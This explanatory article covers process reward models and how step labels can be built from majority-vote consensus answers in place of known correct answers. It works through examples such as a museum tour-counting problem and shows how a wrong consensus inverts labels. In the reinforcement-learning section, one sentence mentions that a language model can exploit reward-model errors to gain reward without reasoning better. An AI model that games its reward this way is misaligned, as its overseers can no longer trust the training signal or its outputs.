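# Training process reward models on majority-vote labels: scoring reasoning steps without known answers

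## What is a process reward model, and where do its step labels come from?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution to a problem. Researchers use PRMs mainly in mathematics, where large language models write out their reasoning before they state an answer and where one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. To train a PRM, developers need many solutions with a label on each step. Labeling by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers use an automatic method that requires the correct answer to each problem. When the correct answer is unknown, they can use the language model's own most frequent answer instead.

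### Outcome and process reward models

A train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. How far does it travel in 4 hours at the same speed? A language model might solve this problem in three steps: the speed is 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60 km/h; the distance is 60 × 4 = 240 km; the answer is 240. Developers usually split the solution into steps at its line breaks. A prefix is the problem together with the first *t* steps.

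An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. Its training labels are easy to produce, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. But this comparison ignores the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the correct answer, 240, through two errors that cancel out gets the same label as a sound one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls such solutions false positives.

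A PRM gives every step a score between 0 and 1, based on the prefix up to that step. If the second step contains a mistake, its score should be low, so a reader can see where the solution went wrong. To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest. Under either rule, a single low step score lowers the score of the whole solution.

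PRMs have three main uses:

- **Choosing among finished solutions (best-of-N).** A language model writes N solutions to a problem, and the PRM picks the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues drew 1,860 solutions for each of 500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Their PRM picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, and their ORM for 72.4%. The two models had different training data, so the gap is not a clean measure. In a smaller experiment the same team trained both kinds of model on identical solutions, with a large PRM in place of human markers, and step labels again did better.
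- **Guiding search.** The PRM scores unfinished solutions, and the search program continues only the promising ones. In beam search, for instance, the program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions after each step and drops the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists search among the situations in which a PRM is most valuable.
- **Supplying rewards in reinforcement learning.** The language model in training receives a reward after each step, where an ORM would give one reward at the end. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in this way. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, against 81.8% with rewards from an ORM.

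Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a PRM because training moves the language model towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including steps it scores highly by mistake. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model can learn to exploit such mistakes and get higher rewards without reasoning any better.

### Labels from human markers

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected at OpenAI. It holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The team preferred to show labelers solutions that its current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

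The labels stop at the first wrong step because it is hard to say what would make a later step correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The later algebra may follow every rule but still rely on the wrong value.

### Labels from continuations and a known answer

To cut costs, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the markers with sampling. Their method needs a gold answer (a reference answer known to be correct) and a second language model, called the completer. The completer takes a prefix and writes several continuations (many papers call them "rollouts"), each of which finishes the solution and gives a final answer. A program then counts how many continuations end in the gold answer.

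Let *K* be the number of continuations, $a_k$ the final answer of the *k*-th one, and $a^*$ the gold answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The count gives two possible labels for step *t*:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*) \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\,\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

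For example, suppose the prefix contains the train problem and the step "the speed is 60 km/h". The completer writes 8 continuations. Six end in 240, one in 200 and one in 600, so the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only one continuation had ended in 240, the soft label would be 0.125, but the hard label would still be 1.

Developers then train the PRM to reproduce the labels. With $r_t$ for the PRM's score of step *t* and *T* for the number of steps, the usual cross-entropy loss is

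$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\Big)$$

Training adjusts the PRM to reduce this loss, which is smallest for each step when the score equals the label. In the example, with natural logarithms and the soft label of 0.75, a score of 0.75 gives a loss of about 0.56, and an overconfident score of 0.95 gives about 0.79. With the hard label of 1, the second term is zero and training pushes the score towards 1.

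Whether soft or hard labels train the better PRM is not settled. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, tested both on a small set of steps. The PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of the steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the PRM trained on hard labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found little difference with 3 million training samples. They then removed the half of the data on which the continuations and a second language model disagreed about where the error was. Hard labels were clearly better when they trained on the rest. They think noise in the labels had hidden the difference.

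The sampling takes a lot of computation because every step needs its own continuations. For the Math-Shepherd data, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with 8 continuations per step. Luo and colleagues reduced the computation with OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. The completer starts from the midpoint. If any continuation reaches the gold answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second; otherwise, it searches the first half. A solution of 16 steps then needs about 4 rounds of continuations instead of 16. OmegaPRM also stores and reuses continuations. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the older method, and the team kept 1.5 million of the 15 million for training.

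### Step correctness and prefix value

Human markers and continuations measure different properties. A marker judges step correctness, or whether the step itself is valid. Continuations estimate the prefix value, the probability that a given completer will reach the target answer from that point. Wang, Li and colleagues explicitly defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

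A step's prefix value and its validity often agree, but not always. Suppose the first step of the train solution had been "150 ÷ 2.5 = 50", which is wrong. A capable completer may correct the division and reach 240 in 6 of 8 continuations, so the soft label is again 0.75. A valid first step towards solving a very hard problem may get a label of 0 because the completer is too weak to finish the solution. Switching to a different completer also changes the prefix value, but not the step's validity.

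Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name PRM for models that judge the current step and call the other kind value models, but in the literature "PRM" covers both. Instructions to human annotators can also combine the two ideas. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators had to find the first step that either contained incorrect reasoning or made the correct solution unreachable without revision. The first criterion concerns step correctness, and the second is closer to prefix value.

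### Testing a PRM with ProcessBench

The benchmark ProcessBench tests step correctness directly. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four datasets, ranging from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, and had twelve open language models solve them. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. Three experts had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions, 2,221 with errors and 1,179 without.

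The model under test must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. A PRM does this through a cut-off: the first step with a score below it counts as the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, sets the cut-off at 0.5. The result is two accuracies, one on flawed solutions ($A_f$) and one on sound solutions ($A_s$). The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

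$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_f\,A_s}{A_f + A_s}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a PRM cannot get a good F1 score by marking every step correct. For example, one PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data recognised 95.0% of the sound solutions to the Omni-MATH problems but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score is 7.7, while the ordinary average of the two percentages would be 49.5.

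Zhang and colleagues also compared PRMs trained on human labels, on labels from continuations, and on the verdicts of a language model instructed to check each step (an "LLM judge"). They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection, averaging the best-of-8 scores over seven benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
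| Human markers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

Human labels gave by far the best F1 score from the smallest training set. We would expect this if continuations measure something other than step correctness. The order of the first three rows is reversed in best-of-8 selection, but the differences are about one point, too small to support a firm conclusion. Best-of-N also counts only final answers, which can be correct even when some steps are wrong. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a flawed step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. Whether one PRM is better than another therefore depends on the test used.

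### Majority voting and the missing gold answers

None of the four PRMs in the table did better on average than a method that needs no reward model. Majority voting over the same 8 solutions scored 66.2%. The method, also known as self-consistency, comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. A language model writes *m* solutions to a problem, and the most frequent final answer wins:

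$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues reasoned that a problem can usually be solved correctly in several ways that all give the same answer, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree with one another. Their results were consistent with this hypothesis. With 40 solutions per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no labels or further training, but it needs answers that a program can match and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not apply to proofs or essays without changes.

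Labels from continuations have a stricter requirement, a known correct answer. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation of OmegaPRM, which can only label problems that come with a gold answer. Benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH supply one for every problem, but most questions one might want to train on have none. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic checking is unavailable for many tasks that matter in practice, and that human evaluation becomes more costly as solutions grow longer.

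Human experts cannot easily label steps when there is no reference answer. The experts who annotated ProcessBench only had to find errors in finished solutions, yet they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Majority voting can still produce an answer without a reference, and a developer can use that consensus answer in place of $a^*$ in the formulas for the soft and hard labels.

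## How are step labels made when no answer is known?

Labelling with a consensus answer differs from the usual method mainly in that a vote has to supply the target answer before a program can check any continuation.

### The labelling algorithm

For each problem, the labelling program works as follows:

1. Sample *N* full solutions from the language model.
2. Extract the final answer of each solution and convert all the answers to one format, so that "42", "42.0" and "42 tours" count as the same answer.
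3. Count the answers. The most frequent one is the consensus answer, $\hat{a}$.
4. Split each solution into steps, and have the completer write *K* continuations from every prefix.
5. Label step *t* with the share of its continuations that end in $\hat{a}$. This is the soft label with $\hat{a}$ in place of $a^*$.
6. Train the PRM on these labels, with the same cross-entropy loss as before.

The solutions that vote can also be the ones that receive labels, and the model that wrote them can serve as the completer.

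Converting answers to one format can change which one wins the vote. Suppose three of ten solutions end in "42", three in "42 tours" and four in "36". Without the conversion, 36 wins with four votes, but once "42 tours" is converted to "42", 42 wins by six to four. *PaceReasoner* (2026), a method for training a model to give brief answers after long reasoning, normalises final answers before counting votes. If no response to a problem gives a readable answer, there is no consensus answer and no reward for agreement. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) trained a PRM on continuation labels and removed every solution without a readable final answer, because such solutions had made the PRM worse in early experiments.

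Majority voting also needs a rule for ties. *SeRL* (2025), which trains a language model on problems it writes itself, takes the shortest of the tied answers. *PaceReasoner* gives the voted answer zero confidence when the two leading answers in its pool of long responses tie. For step labels, dropping the problem is probably safest, because a tie-break would choose between two equally popular answers, and choosing the other one could turn high labels into low ones throughout the problem.

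### A worked example

A museum is open from 3 March to 9 March inclusive and gives 6 tours a day. How many tours does it give? The correct answer is 42, because the museum is open for 7 days.

Suppose the language model counts the days in step 2 of its solution. It correctly writes 9 − 3 + 1 = 7 with probability 0.6, and miscounts with probability *q* = 0.4, writing 9 − 3 = 6. The completer then writes 8 continuations from each version. After the correct step, 7 continuations end in 42, and 1 makes a later error and ends in 36. After the incorrect step, 7 end in 36, and 1 corrects the count and ends in 42.

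If these shares match the model's true probabilities, a full solution ends in 42 with probability

$$(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{7}{8} + q\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} = 0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.575$$

and in 36 with probability 0.425. Given enough solutions, the consensus answer is therefore 42. The consensus step label is 7/8 for the sound step and 1/8 for the slip. Gold step labels would be exactly the same, but nobody had to know that 42 was correct.

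The lead of 42 over 36 is small, so a small sample can miss it. The vote picks 42 about 68% of the time with 9 solutions and about 94% of the time with 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from the error that remains when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Drawing more solutions reduces only the sampling error.

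Hard labels do much worse here. Both versions of step 2 get a hard label of 1, because one continuation after the slip reached 42. This is more likely than not even when each continuation has only a 1/8 chance of reaching 42, since at least one of 8 will do so with probability 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%.

Raising the threshold avoids this problem and still gives binary labels. In *ReARTeR* (2025), a system that combines reasoning with document retrieval, a step gets the label 1 only if more than half of its continuations succeed. This rule gives the label 1 to the sound step and 0 to the slip. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a relative threshold, based on how the success share changes from one prefix to the next. It uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for the first step, or when the previous prefix had no successes. In the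 museum example, the share before step 2 is 0.575. It rises to 0.875 if step 2 is the sound step and falls to 0.125 if it is the slip, so a relative threshold also separates the two. Neither rule depends on where the target answer comes from.

### What the labels cost

Suppose a developer samples 8 solutions to a problem, each with 8 steps, and uses *K* = 8 continuations per step. Completing from every step would require the completer to write 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 continuations. The last step of each solution already states the answer, so a program can label it directly, which leaves 448. The vote adds almost no computation because the 8 solutions already exist.

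Continuations from late prefixes are short. If every continuation brings its solution to 8 steps, the 448 continuations contain as much text as 224 full solutions, which is still 28 times as much as the 8 solutions that decide the consensus answer. Some developers generate more continuations. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* used 16 solutions per problem and 16 continuations per step for its PRM, which would come to 2,048 continuations per problem if each solution had 8 steps.

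The binary search that Luo and colleagues used in OmegaPRM reduces the number of continuations needed. A solution of 8 steps needs 3 rounds of 8 continuations, 24 in total, so 8 solutions need at most 192. Only solutions that end in an answer other than the majority answer need a search. If there are three of those, the total is 72.

However, when the search uses a consensus answer, it finds the first step that departs from the consensus, which may not be the first error. The two are the same only if the consensus is right and the completer is good enough to solve the problem from a correct partial solution.

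The search also uses the same test as the hard label, in which a prefix passes if it has a single success. In the museum example, the slip passes about 66% of the time. When it does, the search places the departure at a later step, such as the multiplication 6 × 6 = 36, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

Steps can also be labelled without sampling continuations. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step in a solution 1 if that solution ended in the gold answer and 0 if not. In effect, the rest of the solution serves as the only continuation of each prefix. They report that the resulting PRM performs reasonably well, and suggest that the variety of the solutions makes up for the less precise labels.

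The same shortcut would work with a consensus answer. In the museum example, a single label would be crude, because one sound step in eight would get a 0. But across many solutions, the labels would average 7/8 for sound versions of step 2 and 1/8 for versions with a slip. A PRM that learned these averages would give the same scores as one trained on continuations.

### Where to hold the vote

The algorithm above takes a majority vote over full solutions that the model wrote from scratch. But labelling also produces hundreds of other answers, one for each continuation, and a developer could use these as votes instead. The two obvious ways are to pool all the continuations for a problem or to hold a separate vote at each prefix.

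Each full solution is an independent attempt at the problem and gets one vote, so the share of votes for 42 estimates the probability that the model answers 42, which is 0.575 in the example. Every prefix also has the same target, so labels can be compared across prefixes.

Some newer methods that reward whole solutions depart from this simple count. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights votes by the model's confidence in its steps and divides the solutions into subgroups for voting. *PaceReasoner* keeps two pools, one with all responses and one with only the long ones. Confidence weights would be easy to add to the algorithm. Separate pools suit step labels less well, because two prefixes of the same problem could then have different targets, and a label of 7/8 would mean something different for each.

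Pooling all the continuations is attractive because it turns 8 votes into several hundred with no extra compute. Some evidence suggests that voting over continuations can work well. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) had seven open models each write one solution per problem, then cut each solution at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model then wrote one continuation from each cut. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most frequent answer among the continuations was often more accurate than the original solution's answer. The gains reached 13% on the 2024 problems and 10% on the 2025 problems. But the baseline was a single answer, so the experiment does not show that voting over pooled continuations is more accurate than voting over the same number of separate solutions.

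A prefix with more continuations gets more votes, which can distort the consensus. Suppose there are five solutions to the museum problem, three with the sound step 2 and two with the slip. If the program generates 8 continuations from each prefix, 42 gets 23 of the 40 votes (57.5%) and is correctly chosen as the consensus. If it generates 16 from each slip and 8 from each sound step, 42 gets 25 of the 56 votes and 36 gets 31. The consensus changes to 36 even though the model and its five solutions are the same.

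Uneven sampling of this kind is common. A solution with 16 steps has twice as many prefixes as one with 8, so it contributes twice as many votes. OmegaPRM samples unevenly on purpose. It prioritizes continuations that end in a wrong answer but start from a prefix that usually succeeds, because the PRM should learn the most about the model's mistakes from them. A pool sampled this way poorly represents the model's usual answers. A pooled vote also comes too late for a binary search, which needs a target answer after its first round of continuations.

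A developer could correct the weights by counting each vote as 1/8 where a prefix has 8 continuations and as 1/16 where it has 16, which returns the share for 42 to 57.5%. *TreeRL* (2025) uses a milder correction for a related problem in reinforcement learning, where several solutions share their first steps and training would count those steps repeatedly. It divides the reward of a shared step by the square root of the number of solutions that branch from it. Square-root weights would be too weak for the museum vote, where 42 would lead by only 51% to 49%. No weighting makes the continuations independent. Those that start from the same mistake share a wrong number of days, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred separate solutions.

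**Within one prefix.** Here the target is the most frequent answer among the continuations of that prefix alone. The label becomes

$$\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_k = a)$$

The most frequent answer is 42 after the sound version of step 2 and 36 after the version with the slip, each reached by 7 of 8 continuations. Both versions therefore score 7/8, so the PRM can't learn from these labels that one of them is wrong.

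This label measures only how much the continuations agree with one another. It tends to rise as a solution goes on, whether or not the solution is right, because each step leaves fewer ways to finish. At the last step it is 1 for every solution.

Hammoud and colleagues measured how concentrated the answers were using entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. They suggest that high entropy could flag unreliable answers. In the museum example, both prefixes have an entropy of about 0.54 bits, so entropy can show that most of the model's answers agree after step 2, but not that the most common answer differs between the two prefixes.

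The table gives the soft label of step 2 under each kind of vote.

| Where the vote takes place | Target answer | After the sound step | After the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | 42 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Pooled continuations, 8 from each prefix | 42 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Pooled continuations, 16 from each slip | 36 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Within each prefix | 42 after the sound step, 36 after the slip | 7/8 | 7/8 |

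Full solutions are the best default, because the result does not depend on how the developer later spends the continuations.

### PFPO: consensus step labels in training

Scoring steps by a vote is slightly older than its use in training. In August 2024, Qi, Ma and colleagues used it to guide a search in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*. Their program, rStar, builds a tree of partial solutions. When a branch reaches a final answer, rStar computes a confidence value from majority voting and adds it to the score of every step on that branch. Later rounds of the search favour steps with high scores. Qi and colleagues chose this method because small language models' ratings of their own steps were close to random. rStar used the scores only to solve the current problem, not to train a model.

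The earliest clear case of training on consensus step labels seems to be PFPO (Pseudo-Feedback Preference Optimization), from November 2024. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, wanted to train language models on problems without reference answers. For mathematics, the model writes 10 or 16 solutions to each problem, and the majority answer becomes the target. The program treats each non-empty line as a step and selects a limited number of prefixes per problem, usually 8 or 10. The same model writes *M* = 3 continuations from each prefix. The score of a prefix *p* is the average result of its continuations:

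$$\hat{r}(p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m$$

For math problems, $r_m$ is 1 if continuation *m* ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{r}$ is the consensus step label. With 10 prefixes per problem, the method needs only 30 continuations.

PFPO then turns the scores into pairs. A preferred prefix $p_w$ and a rejected prefix $p_l$ of the same problem form a pair if

$$\hat{r}(p_w) \ge \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{r}(p_w) - \hat{r}(p_l) > \sigma$$

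The threshold $\epsilon$ sets a minimum quality for the preferred prefix, and $\sigma$ sets the margin by which its quality must exceed the other prefix's. In most of the mathematics runs, $\epsilon$ was 1/3 and $\sigma$ was 0, so a prefix with one success in three could be preferred to a prefix with none.

The pairs go into direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes a language model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected one. For a problem *x*, the loss on one pair is

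$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a prefix, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the model from before this round, and $\beta$ controls how much the two may differ. The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

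This loss uses the scores only to decide which prefix of a pair is preferred, so a pair with scores of 1 and 0 has the same weight as a pair with 2/3 and 1/3. This helps explain why 3 continuations can be enough. In the museum example, with 3 continuations from each version of step 2, the sound step would score higher than the slip 97% of the time and lower only 0.3% of the time, with ties otherwise. However, the two versions differ unusually widely in value, and prefixes with closer values would be ranked in the wrong order more often.

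The training ran in rounds. In the mathematics experiments, the first round used answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, and later rounds used the majority vote. The model had therefore already learned from GPT-4o before its own solutions were used for voting. After each round, the updated model generated new solutions for the next vote. Its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks improved over several rounds.

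### Voting on the output of programs

Jiao and colleagues extended the method to code, where there is no single final answer to count. Two correct programs can look completely different, but a computer can compare their outputs on the same input.

A language model first writes a set of test inputs for the problem, about 10 on average for one of the datasets. The model being trained then writes several programs, and the computer runs each one on every input. The most common output for each input becomes that test's expected output. A mathematics problem is the special case with one test and an empty input.

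Because each test has its own vote, the expected outputs can be correct on more tests than any single program is. Suppose three programs run on three tests, and each program gets only one test wrong, a different one each time. Every vote is then 2 to 1 for the correct output, so all three expected outputs are correct even though each program passes only two tests.

For this reason, PFPO does not require a perfect result. For code, $r_m$ is the share of tests that a finished program passes, and $\hat{r}$ is the average of that share over a prefix's continuations. If three continuations of a prefix pass 10, 8 and 3 of 10 tests, the prefix scores 0.7. The step-level runs on voted tests used $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, so this prefix would form a pair with one that scores 0.25, but not with one that scores 0.35. These margins are much stricter than those for mathematics and exclude pairs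 that a single wrong test could easily reverse.

### Has anyone trained a PRM on consensus labels?

PFPO uses pairs of prefixes to train the language model that writes the solutions. It does not train a PRM, so it produces no classifier that could score the steps of a new solution. An earlier version of the step-level method saved computation by training a reward model on a small set of prefixes with estimated scores, then using it to label the remaining solutions. Jiao and colleagues left this model out and used the estimated scores directly.

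They trained a separate reward model on the data from one of the consensus rounds, including pairs of prefixes. This model is probably the closest thing to a PRM trained on consensus labels. But they used it to score whole solutions in weighted best-of-N and left step-level beam search for future work, so the experiment doesn't measure how well such a model finds a wrong step.

No published PRM appears to have been trained on the labels in the algorithm above, though several come close. Xu and colleagues describe their PRM as self-supervised because the model writes its own training solutions, but the labels still depend on gold answers. *FreePRM* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "without ground truth process labels", discards the step labels in the Math-Shepherd data, but its labels also depend on the correct answers to the problems.

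Other PRMs also need no gold answers, but they get their labels from judgments about the steps. For *ScalePRM* (2025), one language model writes 8 solutions per problem and another checks each step without a reference solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses a language model's own evaluation of the steps. Neither method requires continuations to reach a voted answer.

*AutoPSV* (2024), which labels steps without sampling continuations from each one, lists the ability to learn from questions without answers as an advantage over the continuation method. In principle, the continuation method could also learn from such questions by using majority answers in place of known ones. Yet step labeling is not among the three existing uses of consensus in training that *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) names: selecting solutions for fine-tuning,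 forming preference pairs and rewarding whole solutions in reinforcement learning. The paper adds a fourth use, in which a copy of the model reads a solution that reached the majority answer and then gives word-by-word guidance to the model being trained. This feedback is more detailed than one reward per solution, but it does not include step scores.

The gap may exist because the standard datasets for training PRMs already include gold answers, so developers have little reason to label steps by majority vote. A developer could easily fill it with those same datasets by hiding the gold answers, training one PRM on consensus labels and another on gold labels for the same solutions, and comparing the two on ProcessBench.

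## What happens to the step labels when the consensus answer is wrong?

If the consensus answer is wrong, steps that lead to it get high labels and steps that lead to the correct answer get low ones. In the museum example, this would happen if the slip were more frequent.

### The museum example with a more common slip

In the first version of the example, the model miscounted the days with probability *q* = 0.4, and the correct answer, 42, won the vote. Now suppose that *q* = 0.7 and that the continuations behave as before: 7 of 8 end in 42 after the correct count, and 7 of 8 end in 36 after the slip. A full solution then ends in 42 with probability

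$$0.3\times\tfrac{7}{8} + 0.7\times\tfrac{1}{8} = 0.35$$

and in 36 with probability 0.65. Given enough solutions, the consensus answer is 36.

| Step 2 | Gold step label | Consensus step label, *q* = 0.4 | Consensus step label, *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count (7 days) | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Slip (6 days) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

The two versions have the same steps and continuations and differ only in how often the slip occurs, but that was enough to swap the labels. A full solution ends in 42 with probability 7/8 − 3*q*/4, which falls below one half when *q* passes 0.5. With a large enough vote, *q* = 0.49 gives the gold labels and *q* = 0.51 gives the reverse. A developer could not tell the two cases apart from the labels, because in both cases one version of step 2 gets 7/8 and the other gets 1/8.

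The value of *q* at which the consensus changes depends on how often the model corrects its mistake. If 3 of 8 continuations corrected it instead of 1, 42 would remain the most common answer until *q* reached 0.75.

Consensus labels are less of a problem for steps before the miscount. Suppose step 1 only restates the dates and the number of tours. Its continuations end in the correct answer, 42, with probability 0.35 and in the consensus answer, 36, with probability 0.65, so its gold label is about 0.35 and its consensus label about 0.65. Step 1 is valid, so the consensus label reflects its correctness better than the gold label does. The serious labeling errors begin at the step where solutions split between the correct answer and the wrong consensus answer.

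### How the two labels are related

Write $v(a)$ for the probability that a continuation of a given prefix ends in answer $a$. The gold step label estimates $v(a^*)$, and the consensus step label estimates $v(\hat{a})$. If the two answers differ, no continuation can end in both, so

$$v(\hat{a}) \le 1 - v(a^*)$$

The same inequality holds for the soft labels themselves if both come from the same continuations. It is strictest for prefixes with the highest gold labels. A prefix with a gold label of 0.9 can have a consensus label of at most 0.1, and a prefix that always leads to the correct answer gets 0. A prefix with a gold label of 0.1 can have any consensus label from 0 to 0.9.

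When only two answers are possible, the inequality becomes an equality, and the consensus label is exactly 1 minus the gold label. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of voting, explains that this is because every wrong vote goes to the same incorrect answer. This applies to all true-or-false questions, and to the museum problem if the model only ever answers 42 or 36.

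Exact inversion also reverses every ranking of prefixes. This matters for PFPO, in which Jiao and colleagues trained on pairs of prefixes. With 3 continuations from each version of step 2 and a consensus of 36, the version with the slip now scores higher 97% of the time.

Hard labels blur the difference instead of reversing it, because both versions of step 2 still get a 1 most of the time.

When solutions reach more than two different answers, some prefixes lead to neither the correct answer nor the consensus answer. Suppose a rare solution to the museum problem adds the dates to get 3 + 9 = 12 days, and all 8 continuations from that step end in 72. The wrong vote does no harm here, because that step is labeled 0 whether the target is 42 or 36.

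*TTRL* (2025) calls the same effect on whole solutions a "lucky hit". Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a language model on problems without known answers by rewarding each solution that matches the majority answer. On the AIME 2024 problems, the initial majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were the same as if the correct answer had been used. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's answers, so most wrong solutions also differed from the wrong consensus. *TR-ICRL* (2026), a related method that shows the model messages about its rewards, found a similar gap on AIME 2024, where 16.56% of the majority answers and 71.71% of the rewards were correct.

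These percentages make the rewards look more useful than they are. For example, a model might write 100 solutions to a hard problem, with 17 ending in the wrong consensus answer, 10 in the correct answer, and 73 in various other wrong answers. The 73 correctly get 0, so the rewards are 73% accurate, but all 17 rewarded solutions are wrong and all 10 correct ones get 0. Giving every solution 0 would be 90% accurate.

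Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call a wrong consensus "false-popular". Training then rewards the solutions that agree with it and gives nothing to the correct ones. Step labels pass this error on to individual steps. The worst labels go to prefixes that reliably lead to either the consensus answer or the correct one, and these include the correct steps a PRM most needs to recognise.

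### The "first error" moves to another step

PRM training data often gives the position of the first wrong step in each solution, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains why one position is enough. It labels prefixes instead of isolated steps, and a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues. The labels are therefore a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s that starts at the first wrong step.

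With a wrong consensus, the first low label marks something else. Suppose a solution to the museum problem makes the slip and then corrects it:

1. The museum is open from 3 to 9 March and gives 6 tours a day.
2. It is open for 9 − 3 = 6 days.
3. The first and last days both count, so it is open for 7 days.
4. It gives 7 × 6 = 42 tours.

A human marker would put the first error at step 2, but if the consensus is 36, that step gets a label of 7/8. Step 3 corrects the count, so its continuations should behave like those after a correct count, giving it a label of about 1/8. With a threshold of 0.5, the first step marked as an error is therefore the correction, or the correct count itself in a solution that counts correctly from the start.

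An OmegaPRM-style binary search makes this worse. With 36 as the target, it marks every step of the solutions that end in 36 as correct, including the slip, and searches for a mistake in each solution that ends in 42, even if there is none. If such a solution has a correct count, the search usually marks the multiplication 7 × 6 = 42 as the mistake, because it accepts the count if even one continuation from there ends in 36.

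### When is the most frequent answer correct?

The consensus answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. Write $p(a)$ for the probability that a full solution ends in $a$. With enough solutions, the consensus is correct if

$$p(a^*) > p(a)\quad\text{for every other answer } a$$

The correct answer needs only a plurality to win the vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme case in which an answer that appears in only 20% of the solutions still wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. A problem with only two possible answers is the worst case because all the wrong solutions give the same answer.

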